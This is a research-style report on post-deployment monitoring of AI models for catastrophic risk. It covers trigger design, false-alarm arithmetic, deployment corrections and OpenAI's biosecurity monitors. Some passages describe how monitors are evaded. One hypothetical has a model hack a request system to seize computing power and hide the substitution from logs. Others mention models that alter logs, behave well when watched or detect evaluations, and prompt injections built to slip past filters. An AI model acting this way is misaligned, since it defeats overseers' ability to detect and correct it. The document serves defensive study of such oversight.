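# Monitoring deployed AI models for signs of catastrophic risk

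## What a monitoring trigger is and why rare events are hard to detect

Post-deployment monitoring means gathering information about an AI model after its release: what people ask of it, what it answers and, where it can run programs or browse the web, what it does. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term broadly as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation. Most of this measurement serves everyday purposes, such as finding faults and keeping the service running. A small part aims to notice the first signs of a catastrophe, such as a user getting help with a biological weapon or a model beginning to act outside its developer's control.

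There is no agreed threshold for calling a harm catastrophic. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on what developers should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, defines catastrophe as harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a much lower threshold (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such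 as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The lower threshold is more practical for monitoring, since a logged request for help with a pathogen looks the same whether the attack would kill sixty people or six million.

### Signals, thresholds and triggers

Suppose a user of a study-help app asks its AI model, over several evenings, how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Each request is a signal, an observable sign of a risk, but a signal alone doesn't require anyone to act. A classifier (a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text into categories) might score each conversation between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles weapons work, and the developer might set 0.8 as the threshold, the score at which concern begins. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires someone to investigate or act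 once it is met. For example, if three of an account's conversations reach 0.8 within a week, an analyst must read them the same day.

O'Brien and colleagues work through almost the same case, in which AI makes biological weapons easier to design and opens their design to more people. They propose that the developer act on demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, or a benign agent that requires similar capabilities. The benign agent counts because it shows what the model can do, whatever the user intends. The developer would hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to a list of safety-critical customers, while everyone else returned to the previous generation until the developer had fixed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues call any such restriction on a released model, from a ban on one user to a full shutdown, a deployment correction.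 A program can't establish demonstrable evidence from a log, so after the classifier produces a score, a person has to judge what the user was really doing before the emergency meeting is called.

"Trigger" can also mean a stage in a model's development or deployment that calls for evaluation, whether or not anyone has seen anything alarming. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, commits its signatories to light evaluations at "trigger points" such as a given amount of training or a widening of user access.

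The California act, in AGORA's copy, contains triggers in the stricter sense. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The user of the study-help app has so far only asked questions, so neither deadline would apply, and a trigger early enough to stop him has to come from the developer.

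A monitoring trigger needs both a threshold and a plan for what to do when it is crossed, and many organisations do not yet have both. At workshops NIST held in 2025, Rao and colleagues heard participants call for "deviation thresholds" that would set off a review, and one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

### Why testing before release is not enough

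Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but they still need to monitor them afterwards because some dangers do not exist yet when the tests are run. O'Brien and colleagues point out that outside researchers find ways to get more out of a finished model by giving it tools, building it into agents (software that lets a model take many steps toward a goal on its own) or automating the search for effective prompts. Developers also ship small updates that may skip the full assessment. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company leaves its model unchanged but raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Agent software that used to stall a few minutes into every hour becomes usable, start-ups sell it to ordinary customers, and someone soon uses it to destabilise a small country.

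Other dangers arise only when a model meets real users and systems. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for the most capable models, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the software around them. They also say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. In the pathogen example, a test team can ask the model a thousand virology questions, but it will have a harder time reproducing a user who splits his project into innocent-looking pieces over two months and checks the answers in a laboratory. Rao and colleagues also mention models that detected when they were being evaluated, so a model may behave differently in testing than in deployment.

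Rare failures are also hard to detect because a deployed model handles far more conversations than a test can cover. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations will almost certainly pass a test of 100,000, because the chance of seeing a failure is about 1%. At 100 million conversations a day, the same model fails about ten times daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from smaller tests to predict such failures. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested.

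That is enough to extrapolate from a test of 100,000 queries to 100 million, a single day's traffic in the example. But the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries resemble what people later ask. It also gives the developer only a rate, which can't identify the particular conversations she needs to stop.

### The path of one request

Stopping the right conversation depends on records, and no single party holds all of them. When the user types his question, it goes first to the company that runs the study-help app. That company normally knows the most about him: his account, perhaps a payment card, his network address and his earlier conversations. The app adds its own instructions to the question and uses its own credentials to send both to a cloud host, the company whose servers run the model. The host usually records which customer called, when, and how much computing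 the call used. Whether it also keeps the text depends on its contracts.

The model keeps no log of its own, so the developer's records depend on how the model is deployed. A developer that serves the model from its own systems can log the question, the answer and any classifier scores, though the log may identify the sender as the app rather than the person using it. If an outside host runs the model, the developer may get much less, and in some deployments it gets no records at all. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed supports this in general terms. It reports that developers, hosts and providers each have partial information, and that a developer learns how people use its model downstream only if the company in between monitors that use and passes on what it finds. But activity logs can contain personal data that this company cannot lawfully share without consent.

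The trigger in the example, three high-scoring conversations from one account in a week, runs straight into this. To the developer, ten thousand students and one would-be attacker may look like a single busy customer. The app company could tell them apart but may well have no classifier for weapons work. Time makes it worse. The recitals to the European Commission's chapter warn that information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and that by the time a developer becomes aware of the incident it may be fragmented or gone, which is the drafters' reason for asking companies to document it beforehand. (Logs are also only one of the data sources on O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 list.)

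NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, sorts monitoring into six categories and treats scattered logs as a problem of operational monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks that a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks that its infrastructure gives steady service. Human factors monitoring covers quality and transparency for the people who use the system. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring checks that laws and rules are followed, and large-scale impacts monitoring tracks wider effects on human flourishing. There is no separate category for catastrophic risk. The pathogen user belongs mainly under security, which also covers models that scheme against their monitors, and partly under compliance, since he is presumably breaking the terms of use. (Workshop participants reported that many organisations do not watch for such breaches.)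 Functionality monitoring helps when it reveals an ability that testers missed, and operational monitoring helps because it supplies the logs. Human factors and large-scale impacts monitoring are less useful for finding him.

### During the answer or after it

Real-time monitoring checks a conversation while the model is answering, so that the answer can still be stopped. Asynchronous monitoring happens after the answer or action, for investigation and later response. O'Brien and colleagues use the pathogen example to argue for automatic, real-time blocking, because the potential damage is done once a text explaining how to design a novel pathogen has reached the user. Disabling the user's account contains the incident only if the user has not already shared the design.

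But a real-time check runs on every message, so it has to be fast and cheap to run, and it has to judge an unfinished conversation. An asynchronous check can review a week of the user's activity, use a slower and better model, and refer doubtful cases to a person. It comes too late to stop the first answer, but it may stop later ones, and a weapons project needs a great many answers. It also lets investigators choose when to intervene. O'Brien and colleagues note that cybersecurity analysts sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn who he is and what he wants. Few would take that risk with a user who is designing a pathogen.

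A false alarm in real time turns away a legitimate virologist, while one in a later review takes up more of an analyst's time than most people would guess.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Three numbers describe how well a monitor performs, and a fourth describes the traffic. Recall is the share of truly dangerous conversations that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly dangerous. The base rate is how common dangerous conversations are in the traffic as a whole. The four hang together in one formula:

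precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When dangerous conversations are very rare, a monitor with a low false positive rate can still have very low precision, meaning that almost all of its alerts are false. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are truly dangerous, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1% of the rest, which is about 100,000 harmless conversations with people such as students revising for exams, vaccine researchers and novelists. Its precision is about 0.009%, or one real case in some 11,000 alerts. At five minutes each, reading the alerts takes over 8,300 hours a day, the full working day of more than a thousand analysts, who will stop paying close attention after so many false alarms.

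Better recall would hardly help, since even a monitor that caught all ten cases would have a precision of only 0.01%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11 million harmless conversations. Moving the threshold would not solve the problem either. If the developer lowers it to catch the tenth case and the false positive rate rises to 1%, the analysts face a million alerts a day. Raising it reduces the number of false alerts, but the monitor also misses more real cases.

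Monitoring in stages is more promising. A fast classifier screens all 100 million conversations, and a slower, more accurate one checks only the 100,000 that the first flags. Suppose the second stage has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it keeps 8.55 of the 9 real cases and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Human review then falls to about 84 hours a day, which eleven people could manage, and about one alert in 118 is real. Overall recall falls slightly, to 85.5%, and the second stage cannot recover the real case that the first stage missed.

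This result assumes that the two stages err independently, so that a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is hard to believe, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage come from the vaccine researchers and novelists whose text resembles weapons work, and two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second stage wrongly flags 20% of these conversations instead of 1%, 20,000 remain and the reading takes nearly 1,700 hours a day. In the worst case, the second stage repeats every false alarm from the first and saves the analysts no time.

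Overlap between the monitors' misses does not lower overall recall in this chain, and may even raise it toward 90%, because a conversation needs both flags to reach an analyst. Overlap is harmful when a developer runs the two monitors side by side and relies on each to catch what the other misses. With independent errors, both would miss only 0.5% of dangerous conversations. If every disguise that defeats the better monitor also defeats the other, both miss the same 5%, ten times as many. Attackers keep the disguises that work rather than choosing them at random, so the errors may not be independent.

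An alert can also be correct without indicating an attack. O'Brien and colleagues borrow the cybersecurity term "benign positive" for an alert on real but approved activity, such as a penetration test. A developer's own testers, posing as people seeking a pathogen, could easily produce more than ten such conversations a day.

The example also assumes the developer knows that there were ten dangerous conversations to find, which she would not. Work cited by Rao and colleagues describes correct labels for live traffic as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. She can easily estimate the false positive rate by counting alerts, since nearly all of them are false. Recall is harder to estimate, because her analysts would have to search the 99.9 million conversations that the first stage did not flag to find the one dangerous conversation it missed. In practice she has to measure recall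 on test conversations with known answers, and a figure of 90% there holds for real attackers only to the extent that they write the way the testers did.

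## The 2023 proposal to monitor deployed models for emergencies

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues wrote about deployment corrections for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found very little public work on what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. Most applied research dealt with tests before release. Their proposal draws on cybersecurity, where companies keep standing teams and written plans for break-ins. It covers only models that a developer serves through an interface it controls, such as GPT-4 and Claude, because nobody can enforce a restriction on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers.

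The proposal describes a loop of four stages. In preparation, the developer writes a threat model, which describes how a catastrophe could happen and which weaknesses would allow it, then sets triggers and plans a response to each. In monitoring and analysis, staff gather data on those triggers and sort the alerts. In execution, they apply a deployment correction. In recovery, they repair the model, restore the service and work out why the threat model did not cover the problem. They then use what they learn to update the threat model.

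O'Brien and colleagues kept the part on monitoring short because they expected developers to know the subject already. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes their perspective as institutional and says there is room for much more technical work. The proposal is clearer about who should act on a warning than about how to get one.

### From threat model to correction

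The pathogen example starts from a one-sentence threat model, that AI could make biological weapons easier to design and enable more people to design them. To monitor for this, a developer would need to work with biologists to break the threat into steps and identify which steps would leave traces in her records. The user of the study-help app leaves traces when he asks how to make a virus spread and why an experiment failed, but not when he buys equipment.

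O'Brien and colleagues add that a single threat model may need several thresholds, for example one for demonstrable evidence of pathogen design and another for the model's own skill at virology or protein folding. An evaluation can show that a model has reached the skill threshold before anyone misuses it, whereas evidence about a user is available only after the user has begun the misuse.

Once most users are back on the previous generation after the emergency meeting, the developer still has to contain the incident and fix its cause. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed, but the restricted access can still stop the next person from doing the same. The developer can fix the cause by removing the dangerous ability from the model or training it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the usual refusal training steers a model away from dangerous outputs without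 removing the underlying ability, and that a fix needs a lot of testing because it can introduce new faults.

O'Brien and colleagues rank a developer's possible corrections by severity. The milder ones include banning a user, capping prompts per hour, filtering outputs, shortening the text that the model can process, and forbidding its use in high-stakes settings. Withdrawing the model from nearly everyone is close to the top of the scale, and the most severe correction is shutdown, which can go as far as destroying the model. Severe corrections also hurt bystanders. An emergency service that relies on the model would lose it at the same moment as the attacker, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers beforehand and to include the right to make corrections in contracts.

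The example never defines its hardest term, "demonstrable evidence", which could mean one explicit request, a month of consistent questions, or a design that a biologist has checked. Two analysts reading the same conversations could disagree in good faith, and the proposal has no rule for resolving such disagreements.

### The five inputs

O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers "extend their existing monitoring tools to gather data on selected triggers". As an example of tools that already existed in 2023, they point to OpenAI's policy of checking for abuse with automated flags and human reviewers. They also suggest that the process OpenAI used to build content classifiers for GPT-4 could be extended to new kinds of dangerous content. The developer in the pathogen example would add a category for pathogen design to a classifier she already runs and connect it to an alert.

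Adding a trigger to an existing abuse classifier takes little extra work and keeps the monitoring tied to the threat model, but the new trigger has the same coverage gaps as the classifier. If the classifier doesn't run on traffic from a certain cloud host, a new pathogen category won't cover that traffic either. The new category is also harder to train, because a company has plenty of real spam to use as examples but presumably hardly any real weapons projects.

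The proposal lists five inputs that could feed the triggers, beginning with **repeated evaluations**. The developer tests updated versions of a released model for dangerous abilities, much as it did before release. This can reveal that an update or a new tool has made the model more capable, but not who is using that capability. Repeated evaluation also depends on a regular schedule. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and seven got 10% or less for committing to a regular frequency of evaluation. Only Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced, tied evaluations both to fixed intervals and to growth in computing power.

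**Input-output monitoring** checks what users send and what the model returns. O'Brien and colleagues say that some material, such as viral genome sequences and code that resembles malware, should trigger an automatic response or a security alert in real time. This type of monitoring is the most likely to find the study-help user, but also the most intrusive, because it means examining private conversations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that encryption tools could reduce the loss of privacy, and say that effective monitoring would need research on detecting anomalies.

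**Monitoring during inference** looks inside the model while it turns an input into an output, before any text appears. One tool for this is an activation probe, a lightweight classifier that reads the model's internal numerical state instead of its text. This approach is appealing because users can disguise their words more easily than they can control what happens inside the model. O'Brien and colleagues described this research as relatively new in 2023. They also noted that if an outside company hosts the model, the developer needs that company's help to install the monitor and a data-sharing agreement to get the results.

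**Outside vulnerability reports** come from auditors, academics and red-teamers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They may report a weakness to the developer before anyone has exploited it. To do this, they need access to the model and a reporting channel that someone at the company reads.

**Incident reports** concern events that have already happened. O'Brien and colleagues would collect them from users, the news, social media, hacker forums and databases of AI incidents. All three of their imagined cases rely at least partly on these reports. In the case where a higher prompt limit makes agents usable, the developer learns of the campaign against a small country from investigative journalists. In another, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompt injections (inputs that override a model's instructions) that get past a company's filters. The company's own monitoring flags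 a rise in attacks, but users on Twitter show that many others have gone undetected, and the model is giving out, among other things, a process for making airborne rabies. The company then withdraws the model from everyone, including approved customers, because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. In the third case, customers alert the company by marking answers as unsatisfactory and reporting problems.

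### Sorting the alerts

After an alert, an analyst classifies it as a true positive (a real incident), a benign positive (real but approved activity) or a false positive (a false alarm). Suppose the pathogen classifier flags the accounts of the study-help user, a contractor the developer hired to test the safeguards, and a student revising for a virology exam. The study-help user's case goes on to execution. For the other two, O'Brien and colleagues would have the team adjust the monitoring rules to make similar alerts rarer.

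That adjustment can cause the monitor to miss real attacks. If the team turns off alerts for the contractor's account, anyone who steals his password can use the account without triggering one. And if an analyst mistakes a patient attacker for a student, the correction makes the monitor worse at detecting that attacker.

The team also has to rank its alerts by expected impact. A 2% chance that someone is building a pathogen should come before a near-certain case of petty fraud, even though the fraud is easier to prove and close. The analyst escalates serious cases to the head of the security operations centre, the team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock, who passes them to the chief information security officer. The developer also uses the findings to update the threat model. If the study-help user turns out to have split his project among innocent-looking questions,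 the developer can add a trigger that scores an account's questions together.

The table applies this chain to three kinds of catastrophe.

| Risk | Trigger | Signal | Data source | Existing tool to extend | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | An analyst confirms that an account is seeking help to design a dangerous pathogen, or a benign agent that needs similar abilities | Repeated high scores for pathogen design; outputs that resemble viral genomes | Conversation logs and account records | Content classifier for abuse | Projects split among accounts or apps; laboratory work; open-weight models |
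| Cyberattack | An analyst links an account to an attack on a system whose owner has not approved it | Code that resembles malware; a rise in prompt injections; a victim's report | Conversation logs, network logs and public reports | Abuse flags and the security team's alerts | Attacks spread over months; attackers who pose as approved testers |
| Loss of control | A model contacts a server or uses computing power without authorisation | Requests that no customer sent; unexplained computing use | Network logs, billing records and activation probes | Intrusion detection and usage accounting | Actions on a customer's own machines; a model that alters logs or behaves well when watched |

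*Author's synthesis, drawing on the inputs and cases of O'Brien and colleagues. The triggers are illustrations.*

None of these triggers requires confirmed harm. That matters because, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a developer may see her model help with a weapon, or see someone steal its parameters, but she can't observe the harm that follows outside her systems. They compare such triggers to the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Their own eight criteria call for immediate escalation if a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals its parameters or if its developer loses control of it.

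In a test of these criteria on ten incidents, a state-sponsored espionage operation that used AI led to immediate escalation, a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent led only to an alert, and an alleged ricin plot was discarded. The test assessed whether an incident needed an international response, which is a higher bar than an emergency meeting at one company, and ten chosen incidents can't yield a detection rate. But it did show that even a sensibly worded trigger can't fire unless people have the relevant data and agree on what counts as an incident.

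Triggers based on single incidents also miss harm that builds up across many. Gomez and colleagues mention that the chatbot Grok produced some 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. The total harm was severe, even though each image might have been rated moderate. The case met their criteria only because they grouped incidents with the same cause.

### Testing the imagined shutdown

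The most detailed imagined case has a numerical trigger, so readers can check whether it would work. A user asks a model with internet access to develop a universal antiviral. The model decides it needs more computing power, hacks into the system that receives other users' requests, and replaces them with questions about its own project. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of responses are unrelated to what users asked. Over the next hour, the share rises to about 30%. People see only about a tenth of these responses, because the rest go straight into automated systems. When "unsatisfactory" responses reach 3%, an automatic limit shuts off access for all but a few essential customers.

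O'Brien and colleagues do not specify what the 3% is a share of. If it is a share of all responses, the calculation is simple:

unsatisfactory share = unrelated share × share that people see × share of those that people report

If every person who sees a bad answer reports it, the result at 15% is 15% × 10% × 100%, or 1.5%, and at 30% it is exactly 3%. The limit is therefore reached only at the end of the second hour, and only with perfect reporting. Most people don't rate answers. If one in twenty did, the figure at 30% would be 0.15%, and it would be only 0.5% even if every response on the service were wrong, so the automatic shutdown would never happen.

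Ordinary complaints would reduce the number of bad responses needed to reach the limit. If users already mark 1% of normal responses as unsatisfactory, the total would reach 3% when about 22% of responses were bad, assuming perfect reporting. But the limit would be only two percentage points above the normal rate, and an update that merely annoyed users could push complaints to that level.

Changing the denominator helps more. Suppose the limit counts only responses that people see, and people see a tenth of the good ones too. Then 15% of the responses they see during the first hour are wrong, and the limit is reached if one in five people who see a wrong response report it. Counting only rated responses would make the limit even more sensitive, but people are probably more likely to rate answers when they are annoyed, so the share of bad ratings may exceed 3% even on an ordinary day.

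None of these versions shows what has gone wrong. A drop in satisfaction could come from a bad update, a network fault or a model stealing computing power. The conversation log could even mislead the analysts. The model replaces requests before they reach its other instances, so the log would show sensible questions about antivirals followed by sensible answers. In the scenario, the team discovers the substitution only by asking customers what they had sent. Automatically comparing the customer's copy of each request with the developer's copy would reveal the substitution without relying on ratings, and could do so as early as the first altered request.

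Essential customers keep their access after the temporary shutdown, and about 15% of the responses they receive are still unrelated to their requests, so the model continues to use their computing power. The team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m., four hours after the trouble began, and only then starts the full shutdown. Afterwards, the company also keeps earlier models offline until it knows whether they could do the same. It urges other developers to deny internet access to any existing model trained with more than 70% of the computing power used for this one, until an evaluation for this behaviour exists.

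### Raising an alarm without a trigger

In this story, the chief executive and the security chief are asleep at 5 a.m., so the leader of the night team consults the response plan and shuts the model down without them. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to have this kind of authority even when no measured signal has reached its threshold. General-purpose models can fail in too many ways, and change too fast, for anyone to list every danger in advance, so automatic triggers cover only the dangers their designers thought of. An analyst who notices an odd trend in usage, or an engineer who finds a weakness while working on something else, should be able to start a response.

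O'Brien and colleagues take the model for this from Toyota, where any worker could stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord. The practice limits the damage from a badly set trigger. In the antiviral case, complaints from large customers reach the night team while the satisfaction figure is still rising, and a person could act on them even if the figure never reached 3%. But the practice works only if people are willing to pull the cord, and a false alarm that shuts down a popular AI model costs far more than stopping a production line for a few minutes. They therefore want the response plan to specify who may decide what, who takes over when senior people are unavailable, and how staff should handle strange behaviour that fits none of the known scenarios.

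### Four difficulties and the replies to them

O'Brien and colleagues expected monitoring to run into trouble with coverage, data overload, false alarms and evasion, and they replied to each.

Complete monitoring is difficult because the relevant systems belong to many companies: the developer, partners such as Microsoft in OpenAI's case, cloud hosts, and the makers of apps built on the model. The proposal recommends keeping full records of who can reach the model, by what route, who holds a complete copy and where it runs, and arranging secure ways to share data. An appendix adds that cloud hosts could report how much computing power each customer uses and check the identity of some customers, such as a new one who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. These records would show the developer which activity it cannot see, but it would still need the other companies' cooperation to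 monitor that activity.

The more systems a team monitors, the more data it has to read. O'Brien and colleagues cite cybersecurity research that links this data overload to burnout and high turnover. They suggest guides on preventing burnout and automated tools for parsing the data. This is the weakest of the four replies, because even an accurate monitor produces many false alerts when dangerous conversations are very rare.

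Too many false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention because most alerts prove false. If the response is automatic, false alarms can also cut users off from a model unnecessarily. The 2023 proposal therefore recommends grading both alerts and responses, so that a low threshold triggers a mild response, such as filtering one output, while a shutdown requires a high threshold. This suits rare events, for which even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Wrongly blocking 100,000 answers out of 100 million briefly inconveniences users, but 100,000 wrongful account bans would be intolerable. The proposal also recommends logging false positives and false negatives to tune the monitor. False positives are straightforward to log, but false negatives are cases the monitor missed, so someone has to find them another way first.

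The scheme's most serious problem is evasion. Patient attackers can space out their actions so far that no one connects them, and skilled ones can subvert the monitoring itself. The proposal's example is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hijacked a software company's update process and sent malicious code to thousands of customers. O'Brien and colleagues saw no evidence in 2023 that models could develop such sophisticated attacks independently, but they allowed that an advanced model might evade standard monitoring. Their response is mostly about prevention, which in effect concedes that monitoring can't be the main defence against a capable opponent. They recommend investing heavily in security, learning from those who defend the most valuable targets, and considering not releasing, or not even training, models that are much better at attack unless stronger safeguards exist.

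### Making triggers measurable

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal, proposes numbers where the pathogen example has "demonstrable evidence". It starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk that a developer, or preferably a regulator, will accept. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, is a proxy for the level of danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around the safeguards, is a proxy for how well those safeguards work.

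Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold, so if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a stated level of security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the developer must stop development until they do.

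The accuracy of the arithmetic depends on the estimates behind it. Campos and colleagues would ask experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise by ten percentage points the odds that a criminal group gets malware into a large American company. They admit that such links between ability and harm are hard to establish with current methods.

A developer can keep tracking both kinds of indicator after release. To measure risk, she might follow criminals' growing use of language models or count real incidents in her logs. To judge her safeguards, she might count jailbroken interactions per month, meaning conversations in which a user got around the model's refusals. In the pathogen example, she could give the emergency meeting a definite rule to check. If analysts confirm more than two accounts a month as seeking help with pathogen design, the classifier must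 have a recall of at least 95% on test conversations, or she restricts the model to approved customers.

Counts from a monitor can be misleading, however, because they include only what the monitor finds. Suppose there are 80 jailbroken conversations in March and the monitor has a recall of 50%, so the developer counts 40. In April, attackers find a better disguise, and recall falls to 10%. There are now 200 jailbroken conversations, but the developer counts only 20, so the indicator has halved even though jailbreaks have more than doubled. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this kind of decay, in which users and models change together until the signals no longer fit and lead to the wrong response. A developer whose control indicator depends on a monitor therefore needs to test the monitor's recall regularly, using the disguises that attackers currently use.

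Counting may be the wrong way to monitor very rare events. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a "national security case", which the developer writes before release. If a developer claims that its filters block all help with pathogen design, a single answer that gets through is an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The developer doesn't need to estimate a rate from one case, but one who makes vague claims will have few incidents to report.

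Few companies have published anything so definite. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, December 2024) found no clear and detailed plans for incidents after release in the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues later scored twelve companies' policies, and none got more than 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Nine of the twelve got 10% or less for monitoring new kinds of risk after release. The scoring criteria come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, and several people worked on both papers, so the low scores partly reflect how far the policies differ from the graders' own ideal. The scores also cover only what companies have promised in one type of document, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI reports, in an answer published in the Future of Life Institute's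 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), that it has formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes response practices as fragmented and "sometimes improvised", and calls for tested playbooks and detection tools made for AI.

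## Detecting help with biological weapons in chat traffic

O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could add categories for new dangers to the classifiers they already used against abuse. OpenAI has since done much the same for biology, on a larger scale. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. The company released it with monitors for biological misuse, which it has kept and extended for later models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, explains how these monitors work and how they scored in tests.

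OpenAI switched the monitors on because ChatGPT agent might be able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is the threshold for "High" biological capability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treated it as High to be safe. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI calling it the first model the company had put in that class. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the publication Transformer as saying that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies" for such precautions.

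### Deciding what counts as dangerous help

OpenAI began with a threat model, as the 2023 proposal recommends. With outside experts in virology and biosecurity, it listed the steps someone might take to acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. It called a step critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, several kinds of attacker commonly go through it, and AI could do much of the work.

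The exercise also led OpenAI to expect that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model for weeks or months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still relies on this expectation. It says the company is less concerned about one bad answer getting past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting to succeed. If that is right, a monitor has many chances to detect the attacker, rather than the single chance it would have if one answer were enough.

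From the threat model OpenAI derived a taxonomy with three main categories:

- *Biological weaponization* is help that has hardly any legitimate use, such as hiding an order for synthetic DNA from the checks that are meant to catch it.
- *High-risk dual-use biology* is any help that would make a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying an agent that replicates itself. Much vaccine research falls under this heading.
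- *Low-risk dual-use biology* covers general explanations that would not let anyone carry out an experiment.

A request's risk category depends on the help requested, regardless of who makes the request. If a user of the study-help app asks why some viruses spread through the air, the question is low-risk. If he asks how to make a particular virus spread through the air, the request is high-risk, and it would still be high-risk if a vaccine researcher typed the same words.

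OpenAI uses this taxonomy to train the model to refuse, to build the monitors and to pick accounts for human review. It trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two will make different mistakes, but separate training can't correct a mistake in the taxonomy. If the experts classified a dangerous technique as low-risk biology, the model would explain it, the monitor wouldn't flag the explanation, and no analyst would review it.

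### From the question to the account

A two-stage automated system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answer in all ChatGPT agent traffic. A fast **topic classifier** detects only whether the text is about biology. If it is, a **reasoning monitor**, which is a language model, assigns the response to a category of the taxonomy, and that category determines whether the user may see it.

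A year later, OpenAI added activation probes to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If the pattern inside the model suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the content and either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train and tune the probes separately for each model because the internal patterns differ. It also uses probes in the topic stage, alongside the older classifier, and text goes to the reasoning monitor if either one flags it. This catches more biology-related text and increases the amount the reasoning monitor has to process.

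OpenAI can block an answer without storing anything, but **account review** can find a pattern over two months only if OpenAI keeps some record of the earlier flags. OpenAI has published much less about what it stores than about what it checks. For ChatGPT agent, automated systems and human experts on biological threats review conversations and ban users who try to create a threat. OpenAI also tries to keep banned users from returning under new accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

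By GPT-5.6, OpenAI's response had become more graded. An account that reaches a set level of risk goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, remove the account's access to advanced biology, or suspend or ban it. These are all mild deployment corrections. The risk levels that trigger them vary between products, and OpenAI doesn't publish them, so neither attackers nor people who want to check the levels can see them.

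### The published figures

| System | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
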